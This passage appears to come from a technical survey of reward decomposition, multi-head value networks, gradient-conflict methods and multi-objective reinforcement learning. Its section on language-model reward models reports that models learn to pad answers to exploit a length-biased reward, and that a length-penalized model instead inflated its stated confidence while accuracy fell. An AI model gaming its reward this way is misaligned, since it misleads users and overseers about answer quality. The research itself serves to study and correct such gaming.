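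Their test game, Monster-Treasure, shows why all three parts of the loss are necessary. The agent earns 2 points for finding treasure and loses 2 for hitting a moving monster. The state has six coordinates, two each for the agent, the monster and the treasure. The true split needs eight coordinates in total, because both components depend on the agent's position. Giving the whole reward to one component needs only six, so a penalty on mask size alone would favour collapse. The third part of the loss prevents this, because an empty mask contains nothing that the other mask lacks.

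RD² recovered the two rewards from the total, even when they cancelled:

| Event | True treasure, monster | Learned treasure, monster | Learned total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treasure only | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Monster only | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Both | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | 0.08 |

In every row, one component is too high and the other too low, so their errors at least partly cancel in the total. The masks allow such errors because adding any function of the agent's position to the treasure component and subtracting it from the monster component would change neither the total nor the required coordinates. The criterion therefore narrows the possible splits but does not determine a unique one. Lin and colleagues note that swapping the two components is equally valid.

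The separation was less complete on Atari. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. In two examples of a catch, the component for holes received 0.21 and 0.24, more than it received for filling a hole. Over a quarter of the predicted reward for each catch went to the wrong component.

RD² also changed how the agent uses the parts. It learns explicit component rewards, so it can split the reward for any state and action, including ones its own policy never produced. It then trains a Q-value for each component with joint-policy bootstrapping. RD² learned faster than Rainbow and the earlier distributional method on the selected Atari games, again with three seeds.

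A reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's *RD²* page (2020) wrote that the method's sensitivity to initial conditions was unclear. Another asked whether extra components would stay empty if there were more components than sources of reward. They probably would not, because the method requires every mask to contain something of its own. A third component in Monster-Treasure would therefore have to take part of a real reward or depend on something irrelevant.

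A learner has more information when it observes several reward signals. *LOD* (2025) looks for a small set of hidden objectives behind the rewards of many agents. It models the rewards at time t as $\mathbf R_t = \Gamma \mathbf F_t$ plus noise, where $\mathbf F_t$ holds the hidden objectives and Γ their weights for each agent. Patterns shared between agents can reveal how many objectives there are. But for any invertible matrix A, replacing Γ with ΓA and $\mathbf F_t$ with $A^{-1}\mathbf F_t$ gives the same rewards, so the choice of objectives still depends on the constraints the method adds.

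### Separate heads in language-model reward models

A reward model for a language model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Its score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. People often choose the longer response, so the score tends to rise with length, and the language model can learn to pad its answers.

*ODIN* (2024) tries to separate length from quality. It puts two linear heads on a shared trunk and trains their sum to predict people's choices. An extra loss pushes the length head's score $r^L$ to correlate with the response length L and the quality head's score $r^Q$ not to:

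$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Another term keeps the two heads' weight vectors at right angles. After training, ODIN discards the length head and uses only the quality score as the reward.

Knowing the lengths removes the symmetry between the heads, but the quality head can still collapse. Setting all its weights to zero would satisfy both extra terms, and the length head would then do all the ranking. ODIN prevents this by normalising the heads' weights. The table compares its quality head with an ordinary reward model.

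| | Ordinary | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanishes, but the accuracies in the last two rows suggest that much of the preference for length remains. People chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The accuracies imply that ODIN's quality head scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A head can score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher even if its scores don't correlate with length across all prompts. Even so, both GPT-4 and human raters preferred language models trained with ODIN to ones trained with an ordinary reward model at similar response lengths.

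In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they tested a method that corrects a reward model's scores for length after training. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, four of the models now tended to give shorter ones higher scores, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

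*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested ODIN on mathematics problems. The researchers grouped correct solutions by length and measured how much the average reward varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.12 for ODIN and 0.03 for their own method, CausalRM, which also predicted the preferred solution slightly more accurately.

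CausalRM compresses the trunk's output into two sets of numbers and predicts the reward from only the first. An extra head learns to predict people's choices from the second set, while training changes the trunk to make this harder, in order to keep information about quality out of that set. The method also reconstructs the trunk's original output from both sets together, which stops them from becoming uninformative. Penalties on the amount of information in each set help keep irrelevant details, such as length, out of the first.

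In tests that removed these protections one at a time, the guard against uninformative features mattered less than the guards against leakage and excess information. Without the extra head, the variation with length rose from 0.03 to 0.13, and accuracy on familiar kinds of problem fell from 70.1% to 67.0%. Accuracy fell only to 68.5% without reconstruction, but to 60.4% without either information penalty.

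Heads trained on separate labels can be correlated and still carry different information, so correlation is not always a fault. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one head for overall preference and others for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness, each with its own labels. It assumes that the overall score tends to rise with the combined attributes, as it should if people prefer good answers.

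*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) instead obtains many heads without a label for each attribute. It uses principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to each other and orders them by how much variation each explains. No two heads can therefore be duplicates, and their order is fixed unless two explain equal amounts. But a direction that explains a lot of variation may not match an attribute people would name. The paper represents each benchmark category, such as scientific rigour, as weights on many heads, and suggests that some categories may be redundant because their weights are correlated.

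Training a language model on a quality head can cause problems even when the head is well separated. Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO with a penalty on length, which has a similar purpose to discarding a length head. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. The optimization pressure had moved from length to confidence, which the penalty did not cover.

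Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test scores, and differ only in the language model's starting policy. The correction succeeds cleanly in one case, helps but also shifts another bias in the second, substitutes a new bias in the third, and removes useful information in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to train a model or select responses with the corrected reward, then measure several features of the results. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough of these measurements reported to establish a clean separation. In five of them, including a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues that also separates length from quality, the true reward fell in at least one setting.

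## Interference between objectives in a shared network

Even with correct targets on comparable scales, learning about one reward component can make an agent worse at another. This interference can come from gradients, when a change to the shared weights improves one head's predictions but worsens another's. It can also come from data, when pursuing one component keeps the agent from gathering experience about another. For example, a lander that avoids crashing by hovering never lands, so its landing head has no successes to learn from. Adjusting the gradients can stop the heads from disrupting each other, but it can't supply the missing experience.

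### Conflicting gradients

A head's gradient points in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the other way. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Their inner product is then negative,

$$g_1^\top g_2 < 0,$$

and a small step that follows one gradient to lower its loss raises the other loss.

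Suppose a trunk has only two weights and the heads' gradients are $g_1 = (3, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, whose inner product is −3. A small step against a direction $d$ lowers loss $i$ at a rate of $g_i^\top d$. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0.5), so an ordinary gradient step lowers the first loss at a rate of 3 but raises the second at a rate of 0.5.

PCGrad, the method from Yu and colleagues' paper, subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other:

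$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (3,0) + 1.5\,(-1,1) = (1.5,\ 1.5),$$
$$\tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{g_1^\top g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-1,1) + \tfrac13\,(3,0) = (0,\ 1).$$

The average of the projected gradients is (0.75, 1.25), and a small descent step along it lowers both losses, at rates of 2.25 and 0.5. PCGrad doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

Conflict between gradients isn't harmful in itself, because a very small step along the average gradient still lowers the total loss more than a step of the same length in any other direction. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step of realistic size then lowers the dominant loss less than the gradient predicts and raises the other loss more. They prove that, under such conditions, one PCGrad step leaves the total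 loss no higher than an ordinary step does.

Projection can also stop training too early. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 0), they point in exactly opposite directions and PCGrad removes both, although using their plain average would still lower the total loss. Yu and colleagues consider exact opposition unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which projects the gradients of two reward components to train a language-model agent, cautions that with noise and finite steps, projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

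Projection also doesn't correct scale mismatch. If the first gradient in the example were 100 times larger, the projected gradients would be (150, 150) and (0, 1). The first loss would then fall 45,000 times as fast as the second, up from 4.5 times. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, proves that this imbalance grows with the square of the ratio between the gradients' sizes. Its method rescales the projected gradients to equal length before adding them.

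The heads of a critic conflict only because they share weights, since they could all predict accurately at once. In an actor, a conflict can reflect a real trade-off between objectives. For example, slowing the lander's descent and saving fuel require different throttle settings, and a larger network wouldn't change that.

### How CAGrad balances the heads

CAGrad, which the balanced version of SAC-D uses in its critics, comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*. It starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and looks nearby for the update that most improves the worst-off loss:

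$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i^\top d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The constant c sets how far the update may stray from the average. A network can have millions of weights, so searching for d directly would be impractical. CAGrad instead searches for one non-negative weight $w_i$ per head, with the weights adding up to 1. It writes $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$, finds the weights that minimise $g_w^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\|$, and then uses the update

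$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}.$$

The SAC-D experiments used CAGrad with c = 0.5. In the two-weight example, that setting puts all the extra weight on the second head, whose loss would otherwise rise. The table compares the three updates.

| Update | Direction | Rate of fall, first loss | Rate of fall, second loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | (1, 0.5) | 3 | −0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.75, 1.25) | 2.25 | 0.5 |
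| CAGrad | (0.60, 0.90) | 1.81 | 0.29 |

The CAGrad update equals about $0.5\,g_1 + 0.9\,g_2$, so the larger gradient gets little more than half the weight of the smaller one.

PCGrad lowers both losses faster here, but CAGrad has a stronger guarantee about where training ends. When c is below 1, the update always moves partly along the average gradient, and Liu and colleagues prove that training then approaches a point where the average loss has zero gradient. PCGrad may stop at any point where no loss can improve without another getting worse, depending on the starting weights. In a test problem with two weights, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while PCGrad ended at different trade-offs.

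### Why SAC-D failed on Ant

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that is rewarded for moving forward and staying healthy and penalized for effort. MacGlashan and colleagues traced SAC-D's poor results on Ant to the way episodes end. Even an untrained policy rarely fails badly enough to end an episode, so the replay buffer contains few such endings. When one appears in a training batch, every component's future reward is zero, and several heads are badly wrong at once. SAC-D's average critic loss was far larger on Ant than on the other tasks.

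This explanation was tested by training SAC and SAC-D on a version of Ant that never ends in failure. Both algorithms did better than on the normal version, the gap between them shrank, and the critic loss fell substantially. This is good evidence that the rare endings caused most of the trouble.

It is less clear why ordinary SAC coped better. The partial cancellation of errors described earlier would explain it, but MacGlashan and colleagues only suggest this as a possibility and didn't measure it.

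They also blame "catastrophic gradient conflicts", but their plots show the sizes of the losses, not the angles between gradients. A simple model suggests that large updates could cause the damage even without conflict. In the earlier example of a walk worth 100 points for progress and −90 for effort, suppose both heads read one trunk feature, the expected amount of walking left, and multiply it by 100 and −90. After an unexpected fall, both errors push this feature down, so their gradients don't conflict. But the trunk receives an update 181 times as large as it would from a single critic that multiplies the feature by 10. An update of that size could easily disturb the predictions for ordinary states.

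Adding CAGrad greatly improved SAC-D's results on Ant. MacGlashan and colleagues recorded the weights CAGrad gave the heads, on Ant and on the harder two-legged walker, and found that heads with larger losses got smaller weights. They infer that CAGrad kept one head's huge errors from dominating the trunk. The recorded weights fit this inference, but the researchers didn't try a simpler way to limit the effect of large errors, such as capping each head's gradient. If capping worked as well, it would avoid most of CAGrad's computation. They suggest that more careful handling of episode endings might also make CAGrad unnecessary.

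### A walker that stands still

The harder walker also shows interference in data. Its reward has parts for moving forward, keeping the head steady, limiting effort and not falling. A robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it discovers the penalty for falling long before the reward for progress. MacGlashan and colleagues found that this penalty had the most influence on the agent's actions early in training, while the forward head predicted almost no progress. That prediction was accurate because the agent had learned to avoid falling by standing still.

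Starting the weight on the penalty at 0.01 and raising it slowly to 1 fixed this. Across ten runs, agents with this schedule moved forward significantly more during the first 200,000 updates than agents with the full penalty throughout. According to the paper, the weight comes close to 1 after a million updates, but with the constants in the printed formula it would do so after about 7,000.

The agents in this experiment already used CAGrad to balance the critic's gradients, but the problem still occurred. The forward head needed examples of walking, which the robot wasn't producing.

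The schedule helped SAC-D learn to walk well sooner, but SAC-D eventually did so without it too. A designer could also use the same schedule with a single critic, though MacGlashan and colleagues didn't test this. The separate heads did help them see which penalty was hindering learning.

### How early success delays later learning

An early lead for one objective can also slow learning of another when the two kinds of interference combine. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this effect in a problem with two situations and two actions. The agent earns 1 point for choosing action 1 in the first situation or action 2 in the second. Each situation has its own weight, but raising a third, shared weight makes action 1 more likely in both, which helps in the first situation and hurts in the second.

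Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the agent's chances of choosing correctly in each situation. The cosine of the angle between their gradients is always −½, so they always conflict. With $a = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $b = J_2(1-J_2)$, training changes the two chances at rates of

$$\dot J_1 = 2a^2 - ab, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2b^2 - ab.$$

Suppose the agent starts with $J_1 = 0.1$ and $J_2 = 0.5$. $J_1$ then changes at a rate of about −0.006 and $J_2$ at about 0.10, so the agent gets worse in the first situation while it learns the second. Once it has mastered the second, b is close to zero and $J_1$ can recover at a rate of only $2a^2$. $J_1$ takes about 7 units of time to climb to 0.5 from 0.1, and about 54 from 0.01. The agent's overall score hardly changes during that time, so a plot of its performance shows a plateau.

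Recovery is slow because the agent learns only from actions it tries, and with $J_1 = 0.01$ it picks the right one once in a hundred attempts. Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus disappeared when they trained the agent on the correct answers instead, although the gradients conflicted as much as before. The plateaus also disappeared when the agent learned from uniformly random actions or had a separate network for each situation. The delay therefore requires both conflicting gradients and an agent that generates its own training data. With eight situations, the agent learned the later ones one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

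This model has no value heads, and its conflict comes entirely from a shared weight. The walker's problem comes at least partly from the reward, because early attempts to walk lead to falls. Separate networks remove the conflict in the model but probably wouldn't get the walker moving. Learning from stored experience wouldn't be enough either, because that experience includes only what the walker has already done.

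Schaul and colleagues also propose a way to diagnose the problem when the components are known. The designer first checks whether some components stall while others improve and then trains a separate network for each component on the same fixed data.

### Giving the task priority

GCR-PPO, which Munn and colleagues introduced in September 2025, resolves conflicts in the actor instead of the critic. Its multi-head critic supplies an advantage for each reward term, and each advantage gives a separate PPO loss and policy gradient. The designer sorts the terms into tasks, such as reaching a goal, and regularisers, such as a penalty on motor torque. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task's gradient, the method projects only the regulariser's. When two tasks or two regularisers conflict, it projects both gradients, as PCGrad does. It then sums the gradients and makes one update.

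In the two-weight example, let (3, 0) be the task's gradient and (−1, 1) the regulariser's. Projection changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1), and the average becomes (1.5, 0.5). The task's loss now falls at a rate of 4.5, as fast as if the regulariser weren't there, but the regulariser's loss rises at a rate of 1, twice as fast as under the plain average. The priority rule therefore favours the task, whereas PCGrad is a compromise between the two objectives.

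GCR-PPO earned more reward than PPO on 10 of 13 standard robot tasks, with ten seeds per task. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. The largest gain, 34%, came on a task in which a humanoid walks and handles objects. That task had by far the most conflicts, but the spread between seeds also tripled. Across the 13 tasks, gains tended to be larger where more pairs of gradients conflicted (rank correlation 0.74). But tasks with more reward terms also have more pairs that can conflict, so the correlation may partly reflect how complicated the reward is.

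Munn and colleagues then added style goals, such as long strides or low hips, to a running task and a throwing task. GCR-PPO beat PPO in all 74 variants of running and in 73 of the 99 variants of throwing. The average gain was 79.7% for running and 2.6% for throwing. Within each set, the gain did not correlate significantly with the amount of conflict. They attributed this to combinations of goals that no robot could satisfy together.

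They also tested the parts of the method separately. The table gives the average change in reward compared with PPO, as a percentage of the midpoint between the two scores.

| Method | 13 standard tasks | Running and throwing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate heads only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Projection without priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +41.2% |

On the standard tasks, projection helped a little and the priorities added nothing. With the style goals, the benefit depended on the priorities, since symmetric projection, which doesn't use them, lowered the throwing reward by 65%. Part of this benefit may come from weakening the regularisers, which a designer could also do by lowering their weights. The experiments don't include PPO with lower weights, so they can't separate the two effects. GCR-PPO also lengthened training, by up to 54% on tasks with many reward terms.

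### Agent57's two networks

Giving each value prediction its own network also avoids gradient interference between them. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) took this approach, and its agent was the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games. The agent's predecessor, Never Give Up, trained a single network to value a mix of game points (the extrinsic reward) and a curiosity bonus (the intrinsic reward), for 32 policies that weighted curiosity differently. Agent57 has one network for points and another for curiosity, and adds their weighted values to choose an action. Both networks bootstrap from the action with the highest combined value.

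A small test shows why using two networks helped. The agent starts at a random place in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, and touching a coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. A policy for earning points should go straight to the coin, while a policy driven by curiosity should avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the weight on curiosity grew, the single network increasingly failed to learn the policy for earning points. Two networks worked across a much wider range of weights. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that the problem depends on the coin ending the episode, because otherwise both policies could begin by collecting it.

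The same thing happened in Surround, an Atari game in which capturing the opponent earns a point but also restarts the round. Never Give Up scored about as well as random play until separate networks brought its score close to the maximum. Across ten difficult games, going back to one network lowered Agent57's performance by more than 20%.

This result is good evidence against training one network to predict the value of a changing mix of rewards. It is weaker evidence about separate heads on a shared trunk, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues didn't test. Adding a second network also doubled the capacity and let each network adapt to the scale of its own reward, so less interference is only one possible reason for the gain.

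Agent57's successor, MEME, went back to a shared trunk. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, wanted to save computation and let both predictions use the same low-level features. They kept separate heads for points and curiosity but trained them on the error in their weighted sum. If $Q_e$ and $Q_i$ are the two predictions, β is the weight on curiosity and G is the target for the total return, the gradient is

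$$(Q_e + \beta Q_i - G)\,\nabla(Q_e + \beta Q_i).$$

Multiplying this out gives cross-terms such as $Q_i \nabla Q_e$, in which one head's prediction affects the other's update. Separate losses leave these terms out.

The combined loss made learning more efficient on most of the eight games tested, with three seeds per game. The full MEME agent passed the human score on every game after 390 million frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, but many other changes also contributed to this speedup.

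The drawback is that each head no longer strictly predicts the return from its own reward, because many pairs of predictions fit the same total, as with learned components. Kapturowski and colleagues note that multiplying one head by β still nudges that head towards representing curiosity. The multiplication probably helps because β differs between the policies, so a split that fits the total for one policy may not fit it for another.

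### Surgery, capacity or separate networks

Recent tests suggest that gradient conflicts are not always a problem. Nauman and colleagues trained an agent on several alternative rewards as well as its normal one. On eight humanoid tasks, they removed one alternative at a time and measured how often its critic gradient had conflicted with the normal reward's. Alternative rewards that conflicted more often tended to help more, with a correlation of 0.51. Their effects on learning ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain.

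Training on all the rewards also seemed to reduce the conflict. Gradients for the normal reward and an alternative reward conflicted 51% of the time in critics trained on the normal reward alone, but only 7% of the time in critics trained on the full set. Some of the apparent conflict is sampling noise, since even two batches scored with the same reward conflicted 9% of the time in the normal-reward critics. Nauman and colleagues stress that these are correlations. The agent also explored using only its normal reward, so the alternative rewards didn't directly affect which actions the robot took. They helped only when the network was wide enough, which suggests that a wide critic can learn useful features from conflicting training signals.

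Gradient surgery also takes more computation as the number of objectives grows. *CORE-MTL* (2026) compares PCGrad with equal weighting on a supervised task, labelling attributes in photographs of faces.

| Attributes | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, PCGrad | Seconds per epoch, equal weights | Seconds per epoch, PCGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 88.52% | 88.32% | 86 | 690 |
| 20 | 91.55% | 91.23% | 91 | 1,396 |
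| 30 | 91.40% | 91.41% | 92 | 1,950 |

PCGrad took 8 to 21 times as long and was not meaningfully more accurate. This agrees with Kurin and colleagues' earlier multi-task results. But a supervised network trains on fixed data and doesn't bootstrap, so it avoids the runaway errors seen in Ant.

*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three gradient methods and four special network designs on simulated robots. The underlying learning algorithm mattered more than any of these additions. The paper also found that gradient conflicts mostly harm the critic, which favours balancing the critic, as SAC-D does, over adjusting the actor, as GCR-PPO does. But the robots learned separate tasks, whereas the parts of one reward apply to every action, so the actor may face more conflict when a single reward is split.

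Researchers often treat fully separate networks as the ideal. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025), for instance, compares gradient methods on ten robot tasks and uses ten independent agents as an approximate upper limit on performance. An agent whose reward is split into several parts can't be fully separated in this way, because it needs a single policy. It can have separate critics, which would stop the value predictions from interfering with each other but lose any benefit the heads get from shared features.

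Separate critics might also train faster than a shared network with gradient surgery. On the harder walker, SAC-D needs five predictions, four for the reward and one for the entropy bonus. Even if five separate pairs of critics made each update five times as slow as SAC's, the agent would complete about 35 updates per second, compared with 26 for SAC-D with CAGrad. Ant would be a good environment for comparing these two methods with a wider shared trunk and a simple cap on each head's gradient, because unmodified SAC-D is already known to fail there.

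## Agents whose preferences change or do not add up

Most of the agents described so far maximize one fixed weighted sum of rewards. Multi-objective agents instead keep a vector of values, one per objective, in case the user's priorities change or no weighted sum can express them. They combine the values only when choosing an action.

### Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

A policy's return vector lists its average return on each objective. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. A utility function turns a return vector into a single number measuring how much the user values it. A weighted sum is the simplest kind. For a user who needs both of two objectives, the utility function could be min(x, y), the lower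 of the two returns.

Suppose a delivery robot has three policies, whose returns for speed and care are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on care, they score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no weights select the balanced policy. A user whose utility is the lower of the two returns would choose it, because it is worth 4 and the others are worth 0. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a test task in which a submarine trades treasure against time. The task has ten Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, and weighted sums can select only four of them.

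The balanced policy is not worth choosing if the user cares only about averages over many deliveries. The robot could toss a coin before each trip to choose between the first two policies, and its average return of (5, 5) would dominate (4, 4). In tasks with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of randomised policies have no gaps of this kind, because every mixture of two achievable return vectors is also achievable.

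Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) explain in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* that weighted sums are still awkward in that case. Any weight on speed above one half selects (10, 0), and any below selects (0, 10). At exactly one half, every mixture scores 5, so the target is ambiguous. A user who slowly raised the weight would see the robot's behaviour jump from one extreme to the other.

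Kubo and colleagues use a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff utility, which looks at the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of (10, 10), the unsmoothed version is

$$u(x,y) = -\max\big(w(10-x),\ (1-w)(10-y)\big).$$

Among the mixtures of the two extreme policies, this utility is highest at (10w, 10(1 − w)), so raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the optimum from (5, 5) to (6, 4). Kubo and colleagues prove that under the smoothed version, every set of positive weights has exactly one best return vector, which changes continuously with the weights. Every Pareto-optimal vector is also the best one for some weights. The proofs assume tabular values, but a deep version had the best average rank by hypervolume on eight tasks. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible returns a set of policies dominates.

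### When averages hide the outcomes

Value heads predict average returns. The linear identity makes this harmless with a weighted sum, but the identity doesn't hold for nonlinear utility functions.

Suppose action A leads to (10, 0) half the time and to (0, 10) the other half, while action B always leads to (4, 4). If the utility function is min(x, y), both outcomes of A have a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 4. But the heads predict the average outcome of A, (5, 5), which has a utility of 5. An agent that applies the utility function to these predictions therefore picks A and ends every episode with a utility of 0. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference.

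Whether A is really the wrong choice depends on when the utility applies. If G is the return vector of an episode and U the utility function, the two possibilities are

$$\mathbb{E}[U(G)] \quad\text{and}\quad U(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

The first applies the utility to each episode and then averages the results. It suits a patient who weighs a treatment's benefits against its side effects, because the patient experiences only one outcome. The second applies the utility to the average return, which suits a logistics company that makes many deliveries and cares about its overall delivery time and fuel use. A is worth 0 to the patient, for whom B is the better choice, and 5 to the company.

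The mistake can also go the other way. In an experiment by Vamplew and colleagues, the utility of a vector (x, y, z) was 2x − yz. One action led to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability. Each outcome is worth 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), is worth only 5. The other action always led to (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. The researchers trained a table-based Q-learning agent 100 times at each combination of settings. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, the agent ended up choosing the second action in all but one run, which is wrong if the utility of each episode is what matters. More training would not help, because the averages were accurate.

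Interference can occur even when the environment is not random. In a second experiment, the agent first chose between two rooms. In one room, it could choose between the two outcomes worth 9, and the other room offered the outcome worth 7. The agent broke the tie between the two best actions at random, so its estimate for the first room drifted towards the average of the two outcomes. It then valued that room at about 5 and often learned to go to the other one. Always picking the lower-numbered action in a tie reduced the share of runs with this error by almost 30 percentage points.

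Some runs still failed, apparently because the agent's preferred action kept changing with its estimates. Making one of the tied outcomes worse by 0.0001 on the first objective prevented nearly all the failures. Vamplew and colleagues expect deep networks to be more vulnerable, because earlier research found that the preferred actions of deep Q-networks change very often during training, but they didn't test this.

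One remedy is to predict the probability of each outcome vector and apply the utility before averaging. In the first experiment, this gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9, the correct value. MD3QN, described earlier, learns a joint distribution of returns, but it chooses actions by their expected total and would need a different decision rule. Another remedy is to reward the agent at each step for the increase in the utility of everything it has collected so far. A single critic can learn from this reward, but the agent then has no component values.

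An agent with a nonlinear utility may also need to know what it has already earned. If its return so far is (10, 0), it should pursue the second objective, but if its return is (0, 10), it should pursue the first, even from the same place. Vamplew and colleagues therefore add the accumulated return to the state, along with the time step, which determines how heavily future rewards are discounted. These additions make the prediction problem larger, although one of the main arguments for separate heads was that they make it smaller.

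### Errors near a hard limit

Nonlinear utilities also make overestimation more harmful. If an agent overestimates every action's returns by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a utility with a threshold may rank them incorrectly.

If the user in the submarine task wants as much treasure as possible within 13 steps, a policy that collects 18.5 points of treasure in 14 steps breaks the limit and ranks eighth. Time counts as a negative return, so overestimating both returns by 2.5 makes the policy appear to collect 21 points in 11.5 steps, which moves it to first place. Vamplew and colleagues simulated 1,000 decisions at each level of overestimation. As the error grew, the agent with a threshold eventually chose wrongly almost every time, while the agent with a weighted sum made no mistakes. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum also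 led to mistakes, but fewer than the threshold did.

The researchers added these errors to known values, so the test doesn't show how large the errors would be in a trained agent. But the same weakness would affect a lander with a limit on its crash risk, since a slight underestimate of the risk could make a forbidden policy look acceptable.

### Networks that take the weights as input

Even when a weighted sum expresses what the user wants, the weights may change. A preference-conditioned network takes the weights as an extra input, so one network can learn a policy for every trade-off. The value heads predict unweighted returns, but they also need this input because the weights affect the policy that the heads evaluate.

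*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) is an influential early study of changing preferences. Its agent drives a mining cart that collects two kinds of ore and burns fuel, while the value of each ore and the cost of fuel change. In one test, these weights stayed the same for 50,000 steps and then jumped. The network tended to forget how to act under earlier weights, and its stored experience came mostly from recent ones.

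To address this, Abels and colleagues trained the network on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights chosen at random from earlier in training. They also added a second store for whole episodes whose returns differ widely. The table shows the average regret, which is the gap between the agent's weighted return and the best possible one.

| Training | Ordinary storage | With diverse storage |
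| --- | --- | --- |
| No weights as input | 0.324 | 0.285 |
| Current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 |
| Earlier weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 |
| Current and earlier weights | 0.253 | 0.180 |

With an ordinary replay buffer, giving the network the preference weights as input helped only if the network also trained on earlier weights. A diverse replay buffer helped every version. When the weights instead shifted steadily, over ten episodes at a time, training on the current weights alone worked as well as training on both current and earlier weights, because the agent never spent long enough on one trade-off to forget the others.

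Abels and colleagues also tried learning the best possible values for each objective separately and then weighting them, which amounts to local-greedy bootstrapping. This method performed poorly, and they note that it can work only when one objective outweighs all the others.

A second early method shares discoveries between preferences. In ordinary training, the target for weights ω uses the best next action according to the network's values for those same weights. Envelope Q-learning, from Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, also searches over other weights ω′:

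$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*,\omega^*), \qquad (a^*,\omega^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\omega'}\ \omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega').$$

Here r, Q and y are vectors. If the network learns a good route while training for users who want to save fuel, and that route also suits users who want speed, the values for the second group improve immediately. On a version of Super Mario with five rewards, average utility was 321, compared with 163 for ordinary training.

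The method had more trouble finding all the useful policies as their number grew. In another game, the agent picked one fruit from a tree, and each fruit was the best choice for some weighting of six nutrients. The method found nearly all of the fruits when there were 32, but did worse with 128. It also searches only for policies that a weighted sum can select, so it would exclude the delivery robot's balanced policy.

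### Why coverage still collapses

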